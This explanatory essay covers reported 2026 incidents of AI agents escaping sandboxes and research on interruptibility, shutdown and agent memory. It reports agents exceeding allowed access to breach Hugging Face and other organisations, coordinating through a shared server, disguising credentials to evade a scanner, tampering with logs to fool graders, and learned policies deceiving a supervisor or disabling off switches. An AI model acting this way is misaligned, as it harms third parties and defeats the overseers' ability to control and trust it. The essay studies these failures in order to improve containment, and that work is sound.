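In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their models, during tests or training, acted on computers they weren't meant to reach. Engadget includes Google among the companies with similar reports. Some agents got out through a service they were allowed to use, others through a flaw in the sandbox or a mistake in its settings. In some tests, the testers had deliberately left internet access on, so there was no closed gate. Once an agent is out, a late alarm gives it more time to do harm.

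### A permitted service with a route out

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, suffered the most serious breach. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the agents worked in isolated containers with no direct internet access. Some tasks involved installing software packages, so the containers could contact an internal server that fetched packages from outside for them.

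The outbound network rules blocked direct attempts to reach the internet. On 9 July, they stopped an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then got out through a flaw in the package server, which had the outside connection that the sandbox lacked. On 26 May, agents had already reached the internet through a different flaw in the same server.

The containers were separate but shared the package server, so one flaw in that server could open a route out for every agent. This is a common-cause failure, as when steam from a dishwasher corrodes two relays at once.

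The server also let the agents communicate. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credentials for it, so an agent in one run could leave notes for agents in other runs to find. On 12 May, an agent left a message asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. The credentials allowed them to write files, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw to do this. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

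Between 10 and 13 July, agents combined login credentials they found on the public internet with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents also got into four other services.

On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud environment and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If a gate and a monitoring tool keep their credentials in the same place, an agent that defeats one may be able to interfere with the other. On the same day, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access there. Rebuilding a server does little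 to keep agents out if the surviving files can still give them access.

The test itself put some of the pressure on agents to get out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The request of 12 May also came from an agent whose task depended on a file it couldn't reach. An agent running overnight should therefore have everything it needs inside the gate, or be able to report that something is missing and stop.

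### Flaws in the sandbox

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. Researchers tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

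OpenAI had designed the sandbox to block such an upload. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and submitted its method. Earlier models had given up at this point.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite the method, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing. The leak was harmless, perhaps even useful, but OpenAI couldn't have undone it even if the method had been dangerous.

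In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected a credential in the first attempt and blocked it, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough for an agent that works for hours or days, because each step may look acceptable while the sequence does not. This weakness affects any gate that lets some actions through, but not a gate that blocks everything, since that doesn't depend on assessing a sequence's purpose.

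Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reported a later attempt on 6 November. A sandbox's proxy, the program that relays its network traffic, had stopped working, so the agent lost its approved route to the internet. The agent, which was running an internal research model, wrote its own network code and probed cloud services for another route. A broken proxy would be a safe failure in a simple system, but it leaves the rest of the network equipment in place for an agent like this one to try. If the operator removes the network device from the virtual machine, as the shop's owner could for an overnight job, the agent has much less to probe.

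### Gates with the wrong settings

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* summarises OpenAI's account of the 20 September escape, after which the company paused frontier training. The agent had the harmless task of identifying the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and it failed to contact search engines directly. It then found that the service for looking up internet addresses was passing requests to the outside, and used this to question a public chatbot.

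The access was limited, and the agent did no reported damage. But a channel that can carry a question to a chatbot could also carry a purchase order to a program set up to fill it.

Anthropic's misconfigured tests had worse consequences. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported the company's disclosure on 30 July that two Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organisations, and that a malicious software package published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the public learned of them. According to The Tribune, Anthropic considers the incidents it reported on 30 July and 9 September much more serious than those it disclosed in October.

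Someone can also set up a physical gate wrongly, for example by leaving a second cable plugged in, but an inspector can look for that mistake by following the cables out of the room. A wrong setting in a lookup service is harder to find, because the service still works normally for everyone who uses it as intended.

### Tests with the internet left on

The cases that Anthropic disclosed in October came largely from tests and other internal work in which Claude was supposed to use live websites. The failures were in narrower limits on what it could do there, not in a closed gate.

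In one case, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a scientific tool on a university's website, found a flaw in the tool and ran commands on the university's server. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form although it had been instructed to stop before that step. Such an instruction leaves the decision to the model, so, like a trained refusal, it fails the tests for an external gate. In other runs, Claude got around restrictions in its web tools to retrieve information that normally costs money. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

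OpenAI had also let agents in certain training runs browse the internet through a centrally controlled cache. On 26 May, agents with this access found six exposed Hugging Face credentials, used them to create a repository on the site and then set up a relay there for further requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July breach. The incident shows that "browsing" can include much more than reading. A gate that allows web access for research also has to block requests that change something at the other end, and it can be hard to tell from the outside which requests do that and which only read.

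Other cases are hard to classify. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, hijacked a German-language one and used obscure websites to exchange messages. The article doesn't specify whether those agents had permission to be online.

### Real systems as part of the exercise

An agent that practises on imagined episodes or stored web pages can make mistakes while learning without harming anyone. If the gate then lets its actions through, the agent might treat a real shop or company as part of the simulation. This could explain some of the 2026 cases without assuming the agent meant harm, and it would make self-generated processing especially dangerous behind a weak gate.

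The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit this explanation well. On 13 May, an agent searched Hugging Face's website because it reasoned that its exercise might have come from there. In July, agents inferred that the site might hold solutions to their tasks. They thought the real site had something the sandbox did not. OpenAI also found that models sometimes tampered with their outputs or logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. An agent that hides how it got an answer probably has some representation of that method as forbidden.

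But the agents did treat a real company as part of the exercise in a looser sense, as a place to look for the answer. They broke into that company's servers for the sake of a test score, though OpenAI and METR disagree about what they wanted there. OpenAI concluded the agents were looking for solutions so they could cheat. METR thought the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers.

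The October cases are more ambiguous. One Claude run submitted a police tip form with invented information, but the recipients' system flagged it as spam and did not forward it. Inventing information would have been a reasonable way to practise on a copy of the form, and the Tribune's account doesn't establish whether the model thought the form was real.

Training an agent to recognise real systems might prevent some accidents, but it is a poor substitute for a gate. An offline simulation needs to resemble the real internet to be useful for practice, and the closer the resemblance, the harder it is for the agent to tell the two apart. A gate stops the agent from submitting a form whether it believes the site is real or simulated.

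### Alarms that came too late

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble several times before they connected their agents with Hugging Face:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
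| 5 July | A crashed package server with signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaws and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts on the package server | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

After the repairs, agents were back on the internet by just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July. The alarm that led OpenAI to shut down the test came eleven and a half days later. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion earlier and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

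The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the breach, since it came two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The responders correctly identified the source but let the test continue. They were probably used to seeing attack-like behaviour in a test where models are told to attack things. Alarms for agents in training are generally hard to interpret, because the behaviour that should cause concern may resemble the task.

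OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The system may well be an improvement, but its developers already knew what had happened when they tested it on this case, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar one.

The September escape was a fairer test, and detection worked well. According to Diario TI, the monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it soon afterwards. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

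### What disconnecting the cable would have changed

A physical disconnection would probably have kept all of these agents off other people's computers. What it would have cost differs a great deal from case to case:

| Case | Work that disconnection would have stopped |
|---|---|
| NanoGPT submission | Posting results to Slack, which a person could have done |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Probably little, if the practice targets were on the same isolated network |
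| Hugging Face breach | Fetching new packages, unless staff had stored them beforehand |
| OpenAI's run of 20 September | None of the agent's task, but remote monitoring and control of the run |
| Anthropic's tests on live websites | The tests themselves |

For ExploitGym, the extra work would have been modest compared with the damage from the breach. Its tasks ask an agent to exploit a prepared target, and OpenAI could have kept both the targets and the necessary packages inside the isolated network. Disconnecting the network would not have stopped the agents from taking over OpenAI's own servers inside it. It would also have been difficult, because part of the research environment ran in a public cloud, where customers can change network settings but can't physically unplug a cable.

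Tests on live websites are the strongest argument against disconnection, because stored pages can't replace live ones. A sensible compromise would be to allow live access only for tests that need it and to supervise those tests closely.

The task in the September run was meant to use stored pages, so the agent didn't need a live connection, but the people running the experiment did. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's training system is still not completely separate from outside networks, because operating and monitoring the experiments requires some connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* lists their purposes as metrics, logging and authentication. When OpenAI had its own agents look for weaknesses, they found flaws in almost every one of these services, and those flaws gave them limited internet access.

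Some of these connections look replaceable. Metrics and logs could leave through an outward data diode. Authentication requires a reply, but a server inside the isolated network can send it. The connection used to send commands to a running experiment is harder to replace, and OpenAI might have to post staff at the data centre, the burden Steven Adler warned about.

### What the companies changed

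OpenAI's first response to the breach was close to closing a gate. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then restored a more limited way to execute code and decided case by case which other work could resume. According to the incident report, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing network access from the containers and removed the package server from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model that caused most of the damage. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

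In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Many other jobs had to wait until the company moved them to more secure environments. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing required for the model activity it covered.

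The new isolation rules require a stronger sandbox for any code a model writes and any software its output might compromise. Network controls around the sandbox and separate controls around the cluster must each limit what the agent can reach. Agents and supporting services should also be unable to change their own network boundaries, which is one test of whether a gate is outside the learned system.

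OpenAI designed these controls so that compromising one job or service would not by itself give access to the internet. About a month after it described them, one badly configured lookup service gave that access. The company may not yet have applied the controls everywhere, or the layers may have been less independent than it thought. It has since blocked the September route in two independent layers and limited lookups to an approved list. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

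OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the paper behind the October announcement of offline training, describes how the company then tested its containment. Teams of agents attacked isolated copies of its infrastructure, with access to the code and configuration details. This access made the test demanding, because an ordinary agent in training would have to discover those details itself. The agents escaped from virtual machines, sent messages through a processor's cache, and found new paths to the internet. OpenAI fixed some flaws and reported others to the software's suppliers. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators had not verified all of the fixes.

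OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. That is consistent with these findings if the agents found routes but would have set off an alarm by using them. In that case, OpenAI's containment still depends partly on detection, and the September alarm did not stop the run. OpenAI says it aims to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". A narrow channel for short messages might not count as arbitrary access, but it would be enough to send some harmful commands.

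By 18 November, OpenAI had made this layered approach its general policy. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes inside virtual machines, all within a network perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster. The company says the Hugging Face breach showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It has also begun to require safety cases, which are written arguments that a model and its safeguards are safe enough for the next stage. If all these layers are software that the same agent can search for flaws, a physical switch would probably add more protection than another software layer.

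Anthropic's changes were narrower. It restricted live internet access and updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. The Tribune reports that the updated tools blocked all the known cases in tests, which is a minimum requirement because the company knew those cases in advance. Anthropic was still reviewing records of other web-based tests, internal use and training, and said it would report further incidents.

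### Why the cases give no failure rate

None of these disclosures shows how often containment fails, because the companies have published some of the failures but not how many times agents tried to get out. Five escapes in a hundred attempts would mean the gates were terrible, while five in a million would be a much lower failure rate, though the harm at Hugging Face would be the same.

The number of failures is uncertain. OpenAI learned the extent of the July attack after agents had crashed a server and broken into a company, which noticed the intrusion. A less noticeable escape might never be reported. Anthropic found its October cases because it had widened its review, so a company that searches its records thoroughly may appear less safe than one that doesn't.

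It is also unclear whether to count the July attack as one failure, because the agents shared a server and a message board, or as about 700, because that many agents took part. Treating the agents' failures as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

OpenAI reports that in a test it created after the breach, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of the ChatGPT product. This is encouraging, but it measures how often models misbehave, not how reliable the gate is. The figure is also relative, so the remaining rate could still be too high for a company that runs millions of tasks.

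For outsiders to estimate how well a gate works, a laboratory would have to publish the number of runs behind it, the number with an escape attempt, and the number with a successful escape.

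## Whether an agent learns to work around being gated

A relay that cuts a robot's motor power can affect what the robot learns, even though training can't change the relay itself. Many agents learn from reward, a number that a program assigns to what happens after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation, so that the agent collects more reward. If the relay cuts power and keeps the robot from finishing a job, the robot misses the reward, and training may then favour behaviour that keeps the power on.

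### Two ways to count an interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot's designers give it a larger reward for carrying, say 10 points compared with 6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and bring it inside, so the robot gets no reward for that trip.

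When half of its trips outside are interrupted and earn 0 points instead of 10, a learner that counts the interruptions as results of going outside values a trip at 5 points (½ × 10 + ½ × 0), so it stays in and sorts boxes. A learner that treats the interruptions as externally imposed still values a trip at 10 and keeps going out.

Staying indoors is harmless, but the same calculation can lead the robot to behave worse. Suppose it can lock the door behind it, which loses it 1 point but stops anyone from reaching it. If the robot counts interruptions as results of its actions, a trip behind a locked door is its best option, worth 9 points. If it treats interruptions as imposed from outside, locking the door only loses it a point.

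Because of this indifference, the robot keeps going out while it rains and earns 5 points per trip on average, though it would earn more by sorting. Its designers have to accept that loss to get a robot with no reason to lock the door.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. When a stop signal arrives, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as "stop moving", with probability θ, and otherwise follows its own policy. They call the agent's own policy safely interruptible if there is a way to raise θ towards 1 over time such that the agent still learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. This must hold for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy.

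Q-learning, a common training method, passes this test. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation, and after every step it moves the relevant value towards this target:

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

A similar method, Sarsa, uses a slightly different target:

reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Once the warehouse robot is outside, it can carry a box (10 points) or return with nothing (0 points), and an interruption forces it to return. If γ, the discount on later rewards, is 1, Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 10, the higher of the two rewards, no matter how often the robot is interrupted. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually took and assigns a value of 5.

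A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The update uses a next action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the robot took. That policy would have carried the box, so the value rises back to 10.

The proofs assume bounded rewards and a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often. Constant interruptions would prevent this, so θ, the probability that the agent obeys a stop signal, can approach 1 but never reach it. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, θ = 1 − 1/log *t*, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stop signals after a million steps, which is unacceptable for an emergency stop. A nightly gate mostly avoids the problem because the robot can try every action during the day. If the robot can read a clock, though, night counts as a separate situation, and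 the robot never learns what its commands would do then. This is harmless as long as the gate stays closed every night.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that great learning ability doesn't in itself rule out safe interruptibility.

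Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case most like the kitchen robot's, in which the interruption comes at the same time every night. The agent shouldn't resist the interruption, but it should prepare for it. A robot that acts as if no interruption is coming may pick up a tray of glasses a minute before the gate stops it at eleven. Orseau and Armstrong think this case may need "a completely different solution". In the kitchen, a hand-written routine can lower the arm at eleven, so the learned policy doesn't have to plan for the gate.

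A schedule also makes safe interruptibility harder to test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, uses a simplified version of the definition and warns that this version can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

### Agents whose actions are modified

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a broader problem, in which the action that takes place may differ from the one the policy chose. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations and actions, what is likely to follow each action, and the rewards. To this they add a function:

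P(*a* | π, *s*) = the probability that action *a* takes place in situation *s* under policy π

When the gate is closed, this function gives "do nothing" probability 1 whatever the policy. In other cases, the function can depend on the whole policy, such as when a supervisor inspects a network before letting it act.

An agent might gain by avoiding such modifications. It can steer towards situations where they are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch, or choose actions that don't trigger them. When a gate blocks every command, the robot gains nothing by choosing cleverer commands, but it could still gain by keeping the gate from closing, for instance by hiding the key.

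In one experiment, the agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. In either place it could do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned one point more. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3 points. Langlois and Everitt also ran two tests from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, the agent could disable its off switch, and in the other it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

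| Training method | Behaviour in the oversight test | Points | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, would exploit the flaw in both places | −3 | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the policy's own next action | The same | −3 | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action that took place | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw | 1 | Yes | No |
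| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, would be honest in the simulation, exploits the flaw in reality | 3 | Yes | No |

The oversight test gave the same policies in all 100 training runs. The off-switch result for the changed version of Sarsa is less clear because the chance of disabling the switch rose again late in training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to unstable training.

Evolution strategies repeatedly vary a policy and favour the variations that score best. Because they use only the total score, they found the policy that deceived the supervisor, although nobody had rewarded deception directly. The supervisor caught the Q-learning agent every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that this may make Q-learning preferable, because the supervisor can see that the reward has a flaw.

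The whisky test shows the disadvantage of ignoring modifications. A kitchen robot that learns as if its gate didn't exist might also learn as if its worn gripper still worked perfectly.

### How the training record treats a blocked command

On a normal night, the gate has no commands to block, so the kitchen network learns nothing about it. The network can learn to work around the gate when its commands are blocked, as they would be if a robot were still working at eleven.

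If the policy commands the elbow to lift while the motors are off, the log will probably show the command "lift" and no movement. Q-learning would then lower its value for lifting, just as if the robot had tried to lift something and failed. The proof for Q-learning doesn't cover this case, because it requires the record to contain the action that took place, which was "no movement". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise recommends that, for robots with safety filters, the network that estimates values be trained on the executed action, not the proposed one.

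The program that writes the training record therefore needs to read the mode signal, though the policy doesn't. For a worn gripper, the designer should instead record the command, so that the robot learns what its gripper can no longer do. Discussing the whisky, Langlois and Everitt likewise point out that an agent can behave well in both cases only if the designer can choose how to record each kind of modification.

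Leaving blocked commands out of the record is simpler, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes can also bias learning. If a person stops the robot only when it is about to drop a glass, deleting those episodes makes careless carrying look safe. A timer causes less bias because it closes the gate regardless of what the robot is doing. It would still interrupt slow jobs more often than quick ones, so the remaining records would make jobs look a little quicker than they are. If blocked commands stay in the record, a world model trained on them could learn to predict the gate, and the policy could then practise avoiding it during overnight imagination training.

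Many large networks learn by policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists it with Sarsa as not safely interruptible in its usual form, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all methods of this general kind are easy to fix. Learning to adapt can help when a filter corrects dangerous movements. *FAITH* (2026) uses policy gradient to train a robot policy with the filter on, so that the policy adapts to the filter's interventions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. But moving more safely won't open a gate on a timer, so a robot can adapt to such a gate only by changing when it works or trying to interfere with the gate.

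### Whether the agent can detect the gate

*Discovering Agents* (2022) makes explicit that the agent in Langlois and Everitt's model chooses each action from the current situation, without seeing whether something will modify that action. The agent can still see what happens next. If the kitchen robot sends 50 commands and its joint sensors show no movement, something has blocked them. One such night could be a fault, but after a week of movements that fail at eleven and work again at seven, the pattern is obvious.

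Hiding the switch doesn't stop an agent from learning to work around it. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, point out that a robot exploring at random might lock a door and then collect more reward because nobody can come in and stop it. The robot would learn to lock the door even if it had never detected a switch.

They propose hiding the interruption from the agent instead. When someone presses the stop button, the robot's commands go to a simulated body and its sensor readings come from a simulated world, while the real robot stops or moves under remote control. They tried this in a small grid world, where the agent earned 10 points for each step in a goal cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button that moved the agent away from the goal.

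| Use of the button | Points per trial | Does the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with simulated replies | 9,967 | No |

The last score includes rewards for work that happened only in the simulation. The real robot was away from the goal during 263 of the trial's 1,000 steps.

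Simulated replies can also mislead the agent. If the task is harder in the simulation than in reality, the agent may associate the button with failure and avoid it. If the task is easier, the agent may try to get itself interrupted.

Returning the agent from the simulation to the real world can also reveal the interruption, because the robot is suddenly in a different place and loses reward until it gets back. Riedl and Harrison let a frozen copy of the agent drive the real robot back to work while the learning copy stays in the simulation. When they left out this step, moved the button and removed the penalty for being away from the goal, the agent always learned to disable the button. A kitchen would be far harder to simulate than a grid. The method also assumes that the agent can't inspect or change the circuit that redirects its signals, and a gate that already meets this assumption works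 whether or not the agent has learned about it.

### Gating an agent that has finished learning

In Riedl and Harrison's test, the agent that first encountered the button after training lost over 4,000 points per trial but never disabled the button. Nothing in its training had connected the button with lost reward, and it was no longer learning. Freezing the policy before the gate first closes is therefore the simplest way to keep the gate from affecting what the agent learns.

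A policy that has never encountered a safeguard may handle it badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy trained without a safety filter may never learn to act safely, while one trained with a filter may come to rely on it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that training behind a filter need not reduce performance, provided the same filter stays on afterwards. A nightly gate doesn't meet that condition, because it opens in the morning. If a robot practised by sending commands to an arm without power, it could command wild swings without consequence, and it might send the same commands when the power returned at seven.

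An agent with frozen weights can still learn if it keeps notes. The stock agent might write "orders fail after eleven" and read the note the next day. It could then sensibly place its orders by ten, or look for another way to send them at night.

### Language agents

The results on safe interruptibility concern what an agent learns from its own interruptions. A language model may have learned about off switches from its training text before anyone interrupts it, and it can reason about a gate the first time its instructions describe one. No choice of update rule removes this information. The theory can still help developers avoid rewarding a model for getting past a gate, but it can't establish what the model will do when given a description of one.

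*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that current models usually obey a request to stop, but that none does so in every setting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that clearer instructions removed much or all of the resistance to shutdown in an earlier experiment.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes rewriting an agent's goal so that the agent accepts shutdown, and reports good results in a grid world and with language models that received the rewritten goal in a prompt. The rewritten goal could reduce how many attempts a gate has to block, but like a trained refusal, it can't replace the gate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly asks developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop.

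Whether a language agent notices a stop message depends on where the message appears. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), two older OpenAI models received a stop message while they were checking a server. They acknowledged it in all 20 runs when it arrived in the conversation, but in none of 20 when the server added it to a command's output. A program outside the model, built to end the run when the message appeared, did so in all 120 runs, as its design guaranteed.

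A gate that blocks a request without any message may cause a different problem, which is that the agent mistakes the block for a real result. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested four older models with empty or broken replies from their tools. In 56.6% of valid responses, the models treated the reply as real data, for example by reporting that there were no records. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) used a different measure and found dishonest answers in 14.1% of cases. Requiring the model to state first whether the retrieval had worked cut this to 0.87%. If the stock agent's gate returned an empty reply, the agent might write in its notes that the supplier had nothing in stock, and act on that in the morning.

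An explicit refusal with a reason also reduces repeated attempts. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, explaining each refusal cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. The explanations also increased the number of times agents met the missing requirement and retried successfully, from 34 to 48. This helps when there is a requirement the agent can meet, such as asking the user for confirmation. At night there is none, so the refusal should state that the gate is closed until seven and that nothing the agent does will open it sooner.

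The agent also has to resume its work after the gate opens. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), web agents received changed instructions partway through a task. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the change came late, apparently because they could reuse their earlier work. Smaller models did worse the later the change came. A stock agent that stops halfway through an order at eleven may similarly continue at seven with outdated prices. Restarting unfinished orders from fresh data would be safer, though the agent would first have to check which orders had already gone out.

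## What a closed gate does not stop

Suppose the shop's gate blocks every command from the stock agent between eleven and seven. The overnight job has still changed something, or there would be no reason to run it. It may have rewritten the agent's notes, drawn up a plan for the next day or saved a file, and a training job will have changed the weights of a network. When the gate opens at seven, the agent chooses its actions based on those changes.

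While the gate is closed from eleven at night to seven in the morning, the agent cannot act outside, but its stored state can change by any amount. The agent's next action depends on its state at seven. An operator could remove the night's influence completely only by discarding that state or never opening the gate again, and either would waste the night's work.

### How two true notes become a false rule

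Suppose the shop normally orders 40 crates of lemonade a week, and the agent asks the owner to confirm each order. One week the agent writes two notes:

```
Friday: this week's lemonade order is 120 crates, because of the street festival.
Monday: the owner doesn't need to confirm the lemonade order if it is the usual 40 crates.
```

On Monday night the memory job merges them to save space:

```
The weekly lemonade order is 120 crates. The owner doesn't need to confirm it.
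```

Both notes were true. The job grouped them because they concerned the same order, then shortened them by dropping the mention of the festival and the words "if it is the usual 40 crates". At seven the gate opened, and a few minutes later the agent ordered 120 crates without asking anyone. The daytime policy allows orders to this supplier, so the gate correctly let the request through, and it had nothing to block during the night either.

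If the owner doesn't notice, the agent does the same the next week. Its records now contain two more orders for 120 crates, both of which the supplier accepted and delivered on time. A later memory job that looks for patterns in those records will find support for the false rule, and may write it again even if someone has deleted it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. It points out that deleting a rule doesn't revise the records of actions taken under it or remove other rules derived from those records. Its evidence that this happens in practice is an association between older and newer rules, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

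### How often errors persist in memory

The merging mistake is realistic. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models often group experiences that don't belong together and drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. In one test, they gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve every time without notes, and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles when using the notes. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage.

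Zhang and colleagues also restricted what the memory program could do, in a longer test with similar puzzles:

| What the memory program may do | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Nothing, so the agent uses the raw records | 76.6% |

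They describe editing in place as the most damaging single step, but by these figures, showing the program its old notes did almost as much harm. Either way, the shop would probably do better to keep the Friday and Monday notes as they are.

The failures above were honest mistakes, but *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone plants a harmful instruction in material that an agent reads during ordinary work. In the paper's example, a supplier's document gives payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the details without the date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. The study ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the planted instruction stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful result in 50.3%. Each combination ran each case only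 once, so small differences between systems mean little. The cases were built to cause harm, so the rates don't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked a single planted instruction through a long series of tasks. Depending on the memory system, the instruction affected at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs. In all five systems, it also spread to entries that the agent wrote or changed later. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction had less effect, and in one system it had none. A new agent with few notes may therefore be more vulnerable than one that has worked for a year.

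Memory work can also help. The Brief's *How language agents learn to remember better by sleeping on it* (2026) describes Auto-Dreamer, an offline memory program that its developers trained on how well an agent performed afterwards. It beat the other methods on a set of simulated science tasks while using a twelfth of the memory. But a program that improves average performance can still produce an occasional false rule, and one false rule is enough to make an agent fill the shop with lemonade.

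### When the change is in the weights

Suppose the kitchen robot's world model wrongly predicts that a tall glass slides when the arm pushes it near the rim, when a real glass would tip over. During the night, the control network learns to push glasses along the counter because this is quicker than lifting them, and in the morning the robot breaks one. The owner can read the false rule about lemonade in the robot's memory, but no sentence there tells the robot to push glasses. That habit is spread over many small changes to the weights, mixed with changes that made the robot better at other things.

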